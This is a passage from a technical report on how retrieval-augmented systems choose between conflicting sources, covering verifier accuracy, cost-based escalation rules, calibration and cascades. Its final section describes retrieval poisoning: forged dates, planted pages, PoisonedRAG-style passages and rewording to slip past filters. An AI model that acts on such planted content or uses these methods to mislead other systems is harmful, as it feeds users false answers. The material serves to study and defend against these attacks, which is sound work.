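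A reviewer can do all four parts of full verification if they have time and access to other sources. The screen shows only the two texts, so a clerk in the parking office may be able to decide at once, but anyone else has to look up the tariff. The check also runs only when a new chunk arrives. If the fee changes and nobody uploads the new tariff, the old page stays in the collection with nothing to contradict it.

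### Why a careful reader still gets it wrong

Sometimes the sources contain no deciding evidence, as when the reposted page doesn't mention its text's history. The best response is to report the disagreement or search further, but a procedure may not allow either. CoVer's check on the winning side can return "insufficient", which the program converts to "refuted". The claim that parking costs 2.50 euros would then be labeled "refuted" whether the evidence was missing or contradicted it.

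Models also have trouble simply recognising bad evidence. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) asked models to draw conclusions from the material behind 81 medical meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. None of the models identified and rejected factually incorrect evidence.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed CoVer's mistakes and found that it may give too much weight to a fluent explanation when the question depends on legal, medical or scientific knowledge. Han and colleagues used documents from *HealthContradict* (2025), which are ordinary web pages, not medical literature, so a well-written page with poor evidence is a realistic case.

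Copies can be counted as independent support, even in a system that scores every source. Suppose CoVer checks the claim that parking costs 2.50 euros. The city's notice, with a quality score of 0.8, refutes the claim. A travel site with a score of 0.7 supports it, and so does a blog with a score of 0.6 that copied the travel site. The supporting side wins by 1.3 to 0.8. The later checks use only evidence from the winning side, so the notice has no further influence on the answer. If copies were removed before the scores were added, the notice would win by 0.8 to 0.7.

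The verifier and the model that writes the answer may make the same errors. If each is wrong on 30% of questions, both are wrong on only 9% when their errors are independent, but a check could miss all 30% if they are the same model and make the same mistakes. Zahweh and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to judge conflicts and to answer questions, so a misunderstanding of what a tariff covers could affect both steps.

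Shared preferences also distort the evaluation of verifiers. Wang, Li and colleagues removed the conflict annotations from ConflictRAG's answers and had a language model grade them again. The scores fell by 2.2 to 2.5 points, although the answers were otherwise unchanged. Part of ConflictRAG's measured lead of about 6 points therefore probably came from the grader's preference for structured text.

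Finally, a model may detect a disagreement but not report it, as Zahweh and colleagues' judge did with single changed names and numbers. Verifiers also miss many contradictions. In the table *Contradiction recall ladder data*, a GPT-5.5 verifier found 4 of 23 known contradictions, and no other model found more than 5. A person found 13, but was reviewing known contradictions, while the models had to search the full set.

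The required form of the answer can also hide a conflict. In one prompt, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues gave the model retrieved documents and two options and told it to reply with only a letter, so the reply couldn't mention a conflict even if the model noticed one. For longer reports, they instead told the model to hedge and acknowledge conflicting viewpoints. Reporting conflicts separately from the answer is more dependable, as Zahweh and colleagues do at question time. Their program attaches the judge's warning, so it reaches the user even if the answer presents one fee as certain.

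Removing contradictory passages before the model answers hides the conflict from the user. Wang, Li and colleagues suspect this is why Self-RAG, a method that filters passages by having the model critique them, scored 47.8% on the ConflictQA dataset against 49.2% for ordinary RAG. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### Comparing the verifier with the cheap rule

Because verifiers make all these mistakes, a verdict from one is further evidence about which source is right, and it may be weaker than the dates. Suppose exactly one of two pages is right, the recency rule is right with probability $a$, the verifier with probability $b$, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the verifier is right is

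$$\frac{b(1-a)}{b(1-a) + a(1-b)}.$$

Suppose the newer page is right in 89% of a collection's conflicts, and a verifier is right 73% of the time, about as often as Guo's was on the easier conflicts. When the verifier disagrees with the newer page, it is right only 25% of the time, so a system that always followed it would replace three correct answers for every wrong one it fixed. A verifier that is right 95% of the time would be right in 70% of the disagreements.

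Errors are seldom fully independent, so the formula is only a guide. The labelled sample that can replace Guo's threshold gives a firmer answer if the developer counts the four possible outcomes. The figures here are invented:

| | Verifier right | Verifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recency rule right | 150 | 28 |
| Recency rule wrong | 16 | 6 |

The rule resolves 178 of 200 conflicts correctly and the verifier 166. Only the 44 conflicts that one method gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better, and the rule gets 28 of these right and the verifier 16. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. Testing them on different conflicts would make the comparison even less certain, because one set could be harder.

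The verifier is less accurate than the rule here, but it corrects 16 of the rule's 22 errors. A system that always chose the right method for each conflict would get 194 right. Both methods get the remaining six wrong, and only new evidence or a better verifier could resolve them.

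## Deciding which conflicts to escalate

In the invented sample of 200 conflicts, sending all of them to the verifier would correct 16 of the recency rule's mistakes but replace 28 of its right answers with wrong ones. It is better to send only the conflicts where verification is likely to help, which a short calculation can identify.

### The rule for one conflict

Suppose the cheap answer to a conflict is right with probability $p$ and the verifier's answer with probability $v$. A wrong answer costs $L$, and each verification costs $C$. Accepting the cheap answer costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Escalating costs $C + (1-v)L$, because the system pays for the check and still gets some answers wrong. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when

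$$(v-p)L > C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < v - \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 dollar, verification costs 1 cent, and the verifier is right 90% of the time. The system should then escalate whenever $p$, the probability that the unverified answer is correct, is below 0.89. If $p$ is 0.7, accepting the answer costs 30 cents on average and escalating costs 11 cents.

If the verifier is right only 68% of the time, as Guo's was on the harder conflicts in *The Deterministic Horizon*, the threshold falls to 0.67. Escalating the same 70% answer now costs 33 cents, compared with 30 cents for accepting it. Two of the three extra cents come from additional wrong answers, so escalating would be a mistake even if the check were free.

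The threshold depends on the stakes mainly when they are low.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Escalate below, if $v = 0.90$ | Escalate below, if $v = 0.68$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 1 dollar | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 100 dollars | 0.8999 | 0.6799 |

With two possible answers, the cheap method is right at least half the time, so a threshold of 0.48 means never escalating. With 100 dollars at stake, the price of the check barely affects the threshold, which is almost equal to the verifier's accuracy.

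The rule can improve accuracy as well as save money. In case C from the section on measuring metadata, the newer page is right in 99% of 400 conflicts, 85% of another 300 and 60% of the last 300. That case assumed a perfect verifier. If the verifier is instead right 90% of the time in every group, and the costs are still 1 dollar and 1 cent, the three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Wrong answers | Verifications | Total cost |
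|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every cheap answer | 169 | 0 | $169 |
| Verify everything | 100 | 1,000 | $110 |
| Follow the rule | 64 | 600 | $70 |

Verifying everything makes more mistakes than following the rule because the verifier is worse than the dates on the 400 easiest conflicts.

### When the verifier is better at some conflicts than others

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that this rule is optimal for any two classifiers used in turn, where $p$ and $v$ are the chances of being right on the particular case, not averages. Most real cascades ignore $v$ and escalate whenever the first model's confidence is below a fixed level. The paper shows that this works as well as the full rule if sorting the cases by $p$ gives the same order as sorting them by $p - v$, for instance when the verifier is equally accurate on every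 case.

Escalating the conflicts with the lowest confidence can fail when the verifier outperforms metadata only on certain kinds of conflict. Suppose that in 100 conflicts over parking fees, neither page contains any clue to which fee is right, so choosing by date and full verification are each right half the time. In another 100, one page names the streets it covers, and the dates are right 75% of the time and the verifier 95%. A cascade that can verify only 100 conflicts sends the first group to the verifier, because its confidence is lowest there, and on balance removes no errors. Sending the second group would remove 20.

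Jitkrittum and colleagues give two more ways that escalating based on the first model's confidence can fail. If the reference answers for some cases are random mistakes, both models score at chance on them, and escalating those cases wastes money. If live cases differ from the ones the first model learned from, its confidence may no longer reflect its accuracy.

*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a more general theory: a fixed threshold is the best strategy only when the system's estimates of quality and cost contain no information about the individual case. A developer can often make a rough estimate of $v$ for a conflict by checking whether the pages give details a verifier can look for, such as an effective date or a street name, which two one-line pages lack.

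A slower check isn't always a better one. *RAGScope* (2026) compares ways of spotting answers that the retrieved text doesn't support. A score based on word overlap had an AUC of 0.798 and took about 6 milliseconds per answer. An NLI classifier took 146 milliseconds and reached 0.560, and a dedicated hallucination detector took 223 milliseconds and reached 0.655. The NLI classifier saw only three sentences of the source, which may explain part of its poor result. Still, a cascade that escalated from the word-overlap score to either of the others would probably lose accuracy.

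*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated scoring in education, describes two checks that a developer can run on labelled cases. The small model must be less accurate on the cases it escalates than on those it keeps, and the large model must outperform the small one on the escalated cases.

*CLEAR* (2026), a design for medical questions, adds a safeguard after the check. When the model's memory and a local knowledge source agree but newly retrieved evidence contradicts them, the system changes its answer only if the new evidence directly addresses both the question and the disagreement. This limits the errors introduced when the verifier is less reliable than the answer it would replace.

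### Declining to answer

A system can also decline to answer, or report both fees and let the user decide. C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). If an error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of $c$, the classifier should decline whenever the probability of its best answer is at most $1-c$, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates the rule. The same reasoning applies to escalation, because declining is equivalent to escalating to a verifier that is always right and adds a loss of $c$.

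The system then compares the expected costs of answering without a check, verifying, and declining. Suppose declining costs 20 cents, because the visitor has to phone the parking office, and the other costs stay the same. With a verifier that is right 90% of the time, a check costs 11 cents on average, including its errors, so the system should verify when its confidence is below 0.89 and never decline outright. With a verifier that is right 68% of the time, a check costs 33 cents, so the system should decline when its confidence is below 0.80 and never verify.

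The system can also decline to answer after a check. Suppose the 90% verifier reports whether it found clear evidence. It finds some in 80% of conflicts and is right in 96% of those and 66% of the rest. If the system declines in the second group, the average cost of escalating drops from 11 cents to 8.2, and the system should escalate any cheap answer whose probability of being right is below about 0.92. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) uses a controller that makes a similar choice after every search. It decides whether to remove bad passages, answer, or search again, and it tracks both the largest contradiction in the evidence and the share of the token budget already spent.

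The penalty for declining is hard to set when it isn't in the same units as the penalty for an error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative that doesn't require a penalty for declining. The developer sets an acceptable error rate, and the classifier answers as many cases as it can within that limit.

### Why the confidence has to be calibrated

The rule compares $p$ with a threshold, so $p$ has to be an accurate probability. Suppose a system reports 95% confidence on answers that are right 80% of the time. With the 90% verifier, the rule accepts these answers at an average cost of 20 cents each, although escalating them would cost 11. Chow assumed that the probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that his rule performs poorly when the estimated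 probabilities contain large errors.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. If 60 answers have 95% confidence and 48 are right, the gap is 0.15. If another 40 have 60% confidence and 24 are right, the gap is zero. The expected calibration error is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$.

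A model can have a low average calibration error and still be badly miscalibrated on its confident verdicts. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, measured Jev, one of the decision models from Khatri and colleagues' comparison, on 495 claims that people had checked against a document. Its calibration error was 0.099, but among the claims to which it gave about a 5% chance of being supported, 29% were supported. A cascade would treat Jev's "unsupported" verdicts on these claims as 95% certain and accept them.

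Ranking is separate from calibration. AUC measures how well a model's confidence ranks its correct answers above its incorrect ones, and it doesn't change if every confidence is too high by the same amount. Good ranking is enough for a system with a fixed budget, such as one that escalates the quarter of conflicts it is least certain about, but a system that applies the cost rule also needs calibration.

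Jev's probability separated supported from unsupported claims with an AUC of 0.868, but its confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.722. Do Rosario and Atef stress that only the second AUC matters for escalation.

A developer can use labelled examples to correct miscalibration, but the correction may not carry over to new cases. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, fitted temperature scaling to Jev on a small sample from each of three tasks. On new cases, this improved the probabilities for one task and made them worse for the other two. A single setting for all three would not have worked, because one task needed sharper probabilities and two needed softer ones.

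Confidence should also change with the evidence. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) point out in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* that most calibration work treats the input as fixed. They fine-tune a model so that its confidence matches how often it answers correctly from each set of evidence. For the parking question, such a model should be less sure with the 2022 page alone than with the city's current tariff.

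When retrieved passages contradict each other, models often can't tell which source is right. *NOVA* (2026) therefore trains them to fall back on their memory and set their confidence accordingly. The paper presents this as a cautious way to calibrate, not a way to find the right source, and it wouldn't help with a fact the model never learned, such as a parking fee.

### Conflict type as a substitute for $p$

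Routing by type, as Guo's thesis proposes, avoids estimating $p$ for each conflict by using one average for all temporal conflicts, another for all entity conflicts, and so on. This ignores variation within a type. Suppose the newer source is right in 95% of one half of the temporal conflicts and 65% of the other half. The average is 80%, so with the 90% verifier a system that routes by type verifies them all, at 11 cents each. A system that distinguishes the halves accepts the newer source in the first and verifies the second, at an average of 8 cents.

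Average accuracy may also differ too little between conflict types to guide routing. ConflictRAG, a system by Wang and colleagues, correctly answered 72.1% of questions with temporal conflicts and 73.8% of those with factual conflicts. These scores also include errors in detecting conflicts and writing answers, but they don't suggest that temporal conflicts are safer. A system can also misjudge the type of conflict, and ConflictRAG's classifier identified it correctly for 74.3% of pairs.

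The average for a type also changes from one collection to the next. Pham and Tran make a related argument about rules for choosing between a document and the model's memory. If a share $\pi$ of the documents is reliable, a fixed rule's score is $\pi$ times its score on reliable documents plus $(1-\pi)$ times its score on unreliable ones, which is linear in $\pi$. The best attainable score is a convex function of $\pi$ that lies on or above every such line, so a fixed rule falls short of it except at values of $\pi$ where the rule happens to be optimal. Sending temporal conflicts to the recency rule is a fixed rule in the same sense, so it can't suit every collection.

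### Cascades that detect or classify conflicts

Khatri and colleagues tested escalation on classifying conflicts by type. Each of their 11 decision models classified all 406 test queries, and Gemini 3.8 Flash then reclassified the quarter on which the decision model was least confident. The researchers fixed this share in advance, and selecting the queries requires no labels. Eight of the 11 cascades cost 25% to 37% as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash alone and were statistically indistinguishable from it in accuracy (70.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash alone). The table shows five of the models, with the accuracy that escalating a random quarter would give.

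| Decision model | Calibration error | AUC | Alone | Random quarter escalated | Least certain quarter escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid d1 Ultra | 0.044 | 0.73 | 67.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 0.061 | 0.73 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.059 | 0.65 | 66.3% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 0.188 | 0.76 | 58.1% | 61.1% | 66.0% |
| ScaleDown Classify-1 | 0.090 | 0.64 | 50.0% | 55.0% | 56.4% |

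Microsoft's model is the worst calibrated of the 11 but the best at ranking its errors, and it gained the most over random escalation. GPT-6 Luna Decisions is better calibrated but ranks its errors poorly, and escalating conflicts based on its confidence was no better than escalating them at random.

"Level" is a loose standard with 406 queries, and GPT-6 Luna Decisions counts among the eight level models although its cascade was 3 points behind. Three of the eight were already level with Gemini 3.8 Flash before escalation, so the cascade closed a clear gap for five models. Even a perfect result would show only that a system can identify the type of conflict cheaply, not that it can pick the right source.

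ConflictRAG uses a cascade one step earlier, to decide whether two passages conflict. A small classifier checks the embeddings of each pair, and GPT-4o-mini checks the pairs for which the classifier's confidence is below 0.7.

| Detector | Accuracy on 5,000 pairs | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 89.2% | 0.12 s | $0 |
| Cascade | 90.8% | 0.85 s | $12.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini on every pair | 95.1% | 2.34 s | $34.00 |

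The classifier settled 73% of the pairs without a call to the language model, which cut the cost by 62%. But the cascade recovered only 1.6 of the 5.9 points of accuracy between the two methods. Sending a random 27% of pairs to GPT-4o-mini would have given the same expected accuracy, $89.2 + 0.27 \times 5.9 \approx 90.8\%$, so selecting pairs by the classifier's confidence seems to have been almost no better than selecting them at random. No threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 raised accuracy above 91.3%, so the classifier was probably confident in many of its mistakes.

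### Cascades that check a claim or an answer

Do Rosario and Atef's cascade decides whether a document supports a claim. Jev checks every claim, and GPT-6 Astra rechecks those where Jev's confidence is low. Do Rosario and Atef chose each threshold on one part of the 495 claims and tested it on another.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per thousand claims |
|---|---|---|---|
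| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Perfect routing | 82.9% | 12.1% | $1.60 |

The cascade costs a third as much as GPT-6 Astra and has about the same balanced accuracy, but it accepts unsupported claims at a rate 5 points higher. If approving a false statement is worse than rejecting a true one, the two errors need separate values of $L$, and the system should require more confidence to accept a "supported" verdict than an "unsupported" one.

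Escalating about the same share of claims at random cost $2.81 per thousand and scored 73.4%, and the sample is too small to distinguish that from the cascade's result. So the saving comes from escalating fewer claims rather than from choosing them well. Perfect routing, which escalates exactly the claims that Jev gets wrong, shows how much a better signal could gain. The threshold was unstable. Over 1,000 fits on different parts of the data, the procedure mostly chose either a setting that escalates 17% of claims or one that escalates 65%. Choosing the threshold on the same claims used for scoring would have inflated the result by 1.7 points.

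Do Rosario founded and leads CustomGPT.ai, which sells claim verification, and Atef works there. They disclose this, report the comparisons in which their cascade does worse, and have released their predictions and code. The test pairs each claim with one document, so it doesn't cover disagreement between sources.

Li, Miao and colleagues report better results for the same pair of models on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. On 1,610 new pairs, a cascade with a threshold of 0.9 escalated 31% and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost. The cascade was more accurate because the two models make different mistakes, and GPT-6 Astra was no more accurate than Jev where Jev was confident. On the harder pairs in JudgeBench, which tests reasoning, coding and mathematics, the cascade escalated 65% and was still slightly less accurate than GPT-6 Astra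 alone. Jev's confidence was also less useful when the worse answer had the more elaborate style, which suggests it may be less reliable for conflicts that involve a polished false page.

In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, check its own answers. Checking every answer on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, lowered accuracy from 76.49% to 72.32%. The checks turned 5.94% of all answers from right to wrong, so they can have corrected only about 1.8%. On two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose when a small gate chose which answers to check.

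Their GSM8K results illustrate the escalation rule with measured probabilities. In 38 of 1,319 cases, the model ran out of space before finishing its first attempt. It was right in 15.8% of these before the check and 52.6% after it. In the other 1,281 cases, accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.6% after the check, so checking them would not have been worthwhile even if it used no tokens. The gate verified 3% of the answers and raised overall accuracy from 93.4% to 94.5%. Whether the first attempt had finished gave the system most of the information it needed to decide which answers to verify. But giving the model more space for its first attempt did equally well and used fewer tokens.

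*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts between a document and the model's memory. Its method, context-driven decomposition, asks the model to state the answer the document implies and the answer it would give from memory, compare them, find the premise that causes any conflict, and then decide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method raised accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1% when the documents contained planted errors, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.2% when they were clean.

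Such a method needs a gate to decide when to use it. If half the documents were clean and the gate always chose the right method, accuracy would average 81.5%, compared with 74.0% for ordinary RAG and 72.7% for always decomposing. Chen and colleagues tried a gate in which the same model scores how strongly the document contradicts the model's own answer, and they decomposed only cases that scored above 0.7. On the documents with errors, this gate selected 30% of cases and reached 68.5% accuracy. Selecting 30% at random would give 67.5%, so they present the result only as an illustration.

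### Testing the choice between sources

Most tests of these cascades measure whether a system can notice a conflict, name its type or check one claim. Wang and colleagues tested the choice of source on 200 factual conflicts, but without escalation. The language model in their comparison was right in 78.3% of conflicts. If it were the verifier for ConflictRAG's ranking, the rule would escalate only conflicts where the ranking had less than about a 77% chance of being right.

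*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a fixed rule to choose between conflicting claims by recency, evidence and trust. The rule can abstain but not escalate. The paper separates three measures that any test of such a rule should report. If a resolver settles 150 of 200 conflicts and gets 135 right, its coverage is 75%, its selective accuracy is 90%, and its strict accuracy, which counts abstentions as errors, is 67.5%. Abstaining can never raise strict accuracy, so it is worthwhile only when a wrong answer is worse than none.

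*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, has the design closest to this decision. A program without a language model handles chains of statements about the same fact and flags the ambiguous ones. A language model then reads the flagged statements, in an order that may not be chronological, and picks the one that is true as of a given date. It sees the wording, including any time expressions, but not the true timestamps. This tests escalation on the choice between conflicting statements, but only for outdated ones. Every candidate was presumably true once, so the test leaves out pages that were never right and pages about different zones.

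A developer can run the test on a sample from the system's own collection. When the verifier is the better method overall, Li, Miao and colleagues suggest using about 100 labelled cases to find the lowest threshold at which the cascade loses at most 2 points to the verifier, even on a pessimistic estimate that allows for the small sample. In one sample of 100, the cascade lost exactly 2 points at a threshold of 0.9, but the pessimistic estimate was 4.3, so the method selected 0.95. In their simulations, using the pessimistic estimate cut the risk of losing more than 2 points on new cases from about 45% to about 5%.

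When the metadata method is better overall, as in the invented sample of 200 conflicts, it helps to split the sample by a feature the system can detect. Suppose both pages have dates in 160 of the conflicts and at least one date is missing in the other 40.

| Conflicts | Recency rule right | Verifier right |
|---|---|---|
| Both pages dated (160) | 152 | 134 |
| A date missing (40) | 26 | 32 |

The cheap method has to guess in some of the 40 undated conflicts, so $p$ is 0.65, while $v$ is 0.80. Escalating only these 40 costs 40 cents and raises the number of right answers from 178 to 184. But the evidence for this gain is weak. If the verifier corrected 10 of the cheap method's answers and changed 4 from right to wrong, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five, so the developer should label more undated conflicts before relying on the difference.

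## Forged dates and planted documents

A labelled sample shows how well dates, publisher names and source counts work when nobody is trying to mislead the system. An attacker can usually choose these signals, because the author of a web page writes its title, sets its publication date, names the site and can publish twenty copies of the page. To make the parking assistant quote a false fee, an attacker only has to publish that fee on a page with a recent date.

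Publishers had a reason to manipulate dates before RAG existed. Fang and colleagues point out that search engines favor fresh pages, and that most page updates are minor edits that reset the "last updated" date without changing the substance. Language models also favor passages with newer dates. In one of their tests, models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. When the researchers then put a 2025 date on the rejected passage and a 1980 date on the chosen one, the models reversed up to 25% of their choices on average.

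### What planted pages do to the numbers

Take the earlier collection in which the recency rule is right in 95% of conflicts and no other signal helps, so that $I_{\text{meta}}$ is 0.71 bits. Then someone starts planting newer pages with false values, until one conflict in ten involves such a page. The rule gets all of those wrong, so its error rate becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.145,$$

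and $I_{\text{meta}}$ falls to $1 - h(0.145) \approx 0.40$ bits. The software is the same as before, but the 0.71 bits described a mix of conflicts that no longer exists. The table extends the calculation.

| Conflicts with a planted newer page | Errors of the recency rule | $I_{\text{meta}}$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.71 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 0.40 |
| 25% | 28.8% | 0.13 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 0.00 |
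| 90% | 90.5% | 0.55 |

$I_{\text{meta}}$ rises again in the last row because the older page is right 90.5% of the time, so a rule fitted to the new mix could prefer older pages. A developer who measured only $I_{\text{meta}}$ would judge the 90% collection better than the 10% one, even though the recency rule gives nine wrong answers in ten on the 90% collection.

A router fitted before the attack has the same problem. With the costs from the previous section (1 dollar for a wrong answer, 1 cent for a check) and a verifier that is right 90% of the time, the system should escalate whenever the metadata answer has less than an 89% chance of being right. The old router estimates that chance at 95% and accepts every newer page. The true figure is now 85.5%, so accepting costs an average of 14.5 cents per conflict, while verifying would cost 11 cents.

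But the verifier's 90% accuracy also predates the attack. If the verifier gets only half of the planted cases right, its overall accuracy drops to 86%, a verified conflict costs 15 cents, and accepting the newer page is again slightly cheaper. Verification is cheaper here only if the verifier is right in more than 55% of the planted cases.

A fresh labelled sample would expose an attack this broad, because the rule would make about 29 mistakes in 200 conflicts instead of 10. But an attacker usually wants to change one answer rather than a tenth of the collection. If planted pages affect 10 conflicts in 10,000, the error rate rises from 5% to 5.1%, which no sample of practical size could detect, and the system still gives the attacker's answer every time someone asks the targeted question.

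### False dates and false publishers

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such manipulation lowers accuracy. It reports that in two earlier benchmarks nearly every wrong document is older than the correct one, so a model can score well by picking the newest. Its own benchmark has 144 questions about changing facts and several kinds of wrong document. Some are real pages that answer a slightly different question, often with a later date. Others are outdated pages with a refreshed date, like the repost in the parking example, or copies of the correct page with a name or value swapped. The table gives the accuracy of three models that read all the documents at once.

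| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ones only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| With outdated and off-target pages | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| With redated and fabricated pages too | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| The same, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

The last four rows had about the same amount of text, so the kind of document explains most of the drop. The planted pages had deliberately suspicious addresses, which a real attacker would avoid, so the bottom row is probably closer to a real attack. The tests used small models because testing a larger one could have cost nearly $900, and larger models may resist better.

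The researchers also swapped metadata between correct and wrong documents without changing the text. Swapping timestamps among outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping web domains among planted pages lowered it by 23.6 points. The two tests used different documents, so the results don't prove that publishers matter three times as much as dates, but both signals outweighed some of the evidence in the text.

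Prompting the models to judge each document before answering helped two of the three. With addresses visible, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen3.8-27B from 43.1% to 59.0%, but GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 34.8% to 19.8%.

### One planted source among agreeing ones

The conflict benchmark that Khatri and colleagues used has only four misinformation queries in its test set, so they created more. They took 96 queries whose search results agreed and contained the known answer at least once. GPT-4.1-mini, which was not one of the tested systems, proposed a plausible wrong answer for each query. A program then replaced the right answer with the wrong one throughout a single result. Every system classified both the clean and planted versions of each query, and the correct label for the planted version was "misinformation".

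The 11 decision models flagged between 7.3% and 66.7% of the planted versions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 52.1%. The table shows six of these models. The AUC measures how well the probability of misinformation a model assigns separates planted from clean versions.

| System | Planted versions flagged | Clean versions flagged | Difference in points | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 66.7% | 17.7% | 49.0 | 0.81 |
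| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 50.0% | 3.1% | 46.9 | 0.86 |
| Liquid d1 Ultra | 41.7% | 2.1% | 39.6 | 0.85 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 24.0% | 1.0% | 22.9 | 0.81 |
| Baseten Elephant-1 | 11.5% | 0.0% | 11.5 | 0.78 |
| ScaleDown Classify-1 | 7.3% | 2.1% | 5.2 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% | 3.1% | 49.0 | n/a |

With false alarms subtracted, eight of the 11 decision models were significantly worse than Gemini 3.8 Flash and three were level with it. The models' probabilities were more informative than their labels. Elephant-1 flagged only 11 planted versions, yet its probability of misinformation separated planted from clean versions with an AUC of 0.78. A planted source usually raises that probability without making it the largest of the model's five probabilities. Khatri and colleagues suggest flagging a source when its probability of misinformation passes a lower threshold chosen from labelled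 cases, though they didn't test one.

False alarms matter because planted sources are presumably rare. If 100 of 10,000 queries contained one, Decider v1.2's label would flag 50 of those and about 310 clean queries, so roughly one alarm in seven would be real. For Jev 1.13, it would be one in 27. These alarms can reasonably trigger a check, but a system that deleted every flagged source would mostly delete good ones.

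A real attack could be harder to spot than the one in this test. The planted result conflicted with about eight others that agreed with each other. The program replaced only the answer and left the date and web address unchanged, so the rest of the page could still contradict the false answer. The test measured whether a classifier recognises a false source, not how often a model that writes answers would repeat the false value.

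### Poisoned collections

A planted page can affect an answer only if the search step retrieves it. In 2024, Zou and colleagues used an attack called PoisonedRAG to show that a few passages written for one question can displace the genuine results and lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer. Researchers measure such attacks by the share of targeted questions that get the attacker's answer.

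*TRIS* (2026) reports shares of 67%, 87% and 64% on three question sets when the system retrieves 50 passages. Its defence filters passages in three layers that examine their embeddings, internal structure and consistency, and cut the shares to 3%, 14% and 4%. The attack had reduced correct answers to between 13% and 33%, and the defence raised them to between 58% and 76%.

An attacker who knows about the structural filter can reword passages to get past it. On one question set, 32% of these attacks succeeded without the consistency layer and 15% with it. Attacks that exploit the retrieval model's internals still succeeded 27.8% of the time on that set, down from about 74%. The defence added 16 to 19 seconds per query, so it belongs with full verification rather than with the quick signals.

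*RAGSentinel* (2026) explains why filters based on wording are hard to maintain. Early attacks often left odd strings of words that a program could spot, but attackers can now use a language model to write fluent, plausible pages, so these filters rely on features that the attacker chooses.

Repetition helps an attacker, because it swayed every model that Schuster and colleagues tested. A second copy of a table from the same account shifted preferences by 30 points on average. Attributing the copy to a second account raised the shift only to 34 points, so an attacker gains little by inventing extra accounts.

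### Provenance that authors cannot set

A system can base its rules on records that the author of a page can't edit. The simplest is the date when the system's own crawler, or a public web archive, first stored a text. A page dated 2025 that matches a copy archived in 2022 is a repost, and a program can find the match without interpreting the text. In a private collection, the server can record who uploaded each file and when, and the system can ignore the date inside the file.

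Language models that invent experts tend to produce the same names, often in the same pairs. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found these nonexistent people listed as authors on 1,655 records in Zenodo, a research repository that CERN operates. The records named journals that don't exist, and 991 of them arrived in a single month. Server timestamps at DataCite, the registry that issues the records' DOIs (permanent identifiers), proved that the publication dates were backdated. The DOIs are genuine and scholarly indexes collect them automatically, so a rule that trusts anything with a DOI would accept all the records.

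If someone writes a page in 2025 that states a false fee, server timestamps and archives can't expose it, because its date is accurate. To catch it, the system needs to know who published the page. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key published a text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the text is true. Most web pages have no signature, so a missing one proves little unless the collection's owner requires signatures.

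Ranking sources by authority also depends on knowing where each document came from. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance score by a reliability score for its source, and tests under limited conditions how well this suppresses injected documents. In an invented example, the city's page has a relevance of 0.80 and a reliability of 0.9, for a score of 0.72. A planted page with a relevance of 0.95 and a reliability of 0.5 scores 0.48 and ranks below it. But if the system takes the publisher's name from the page itself, a planted page that names the city gets the city's reliability of 0.9, scores 0.86 and ranks first.

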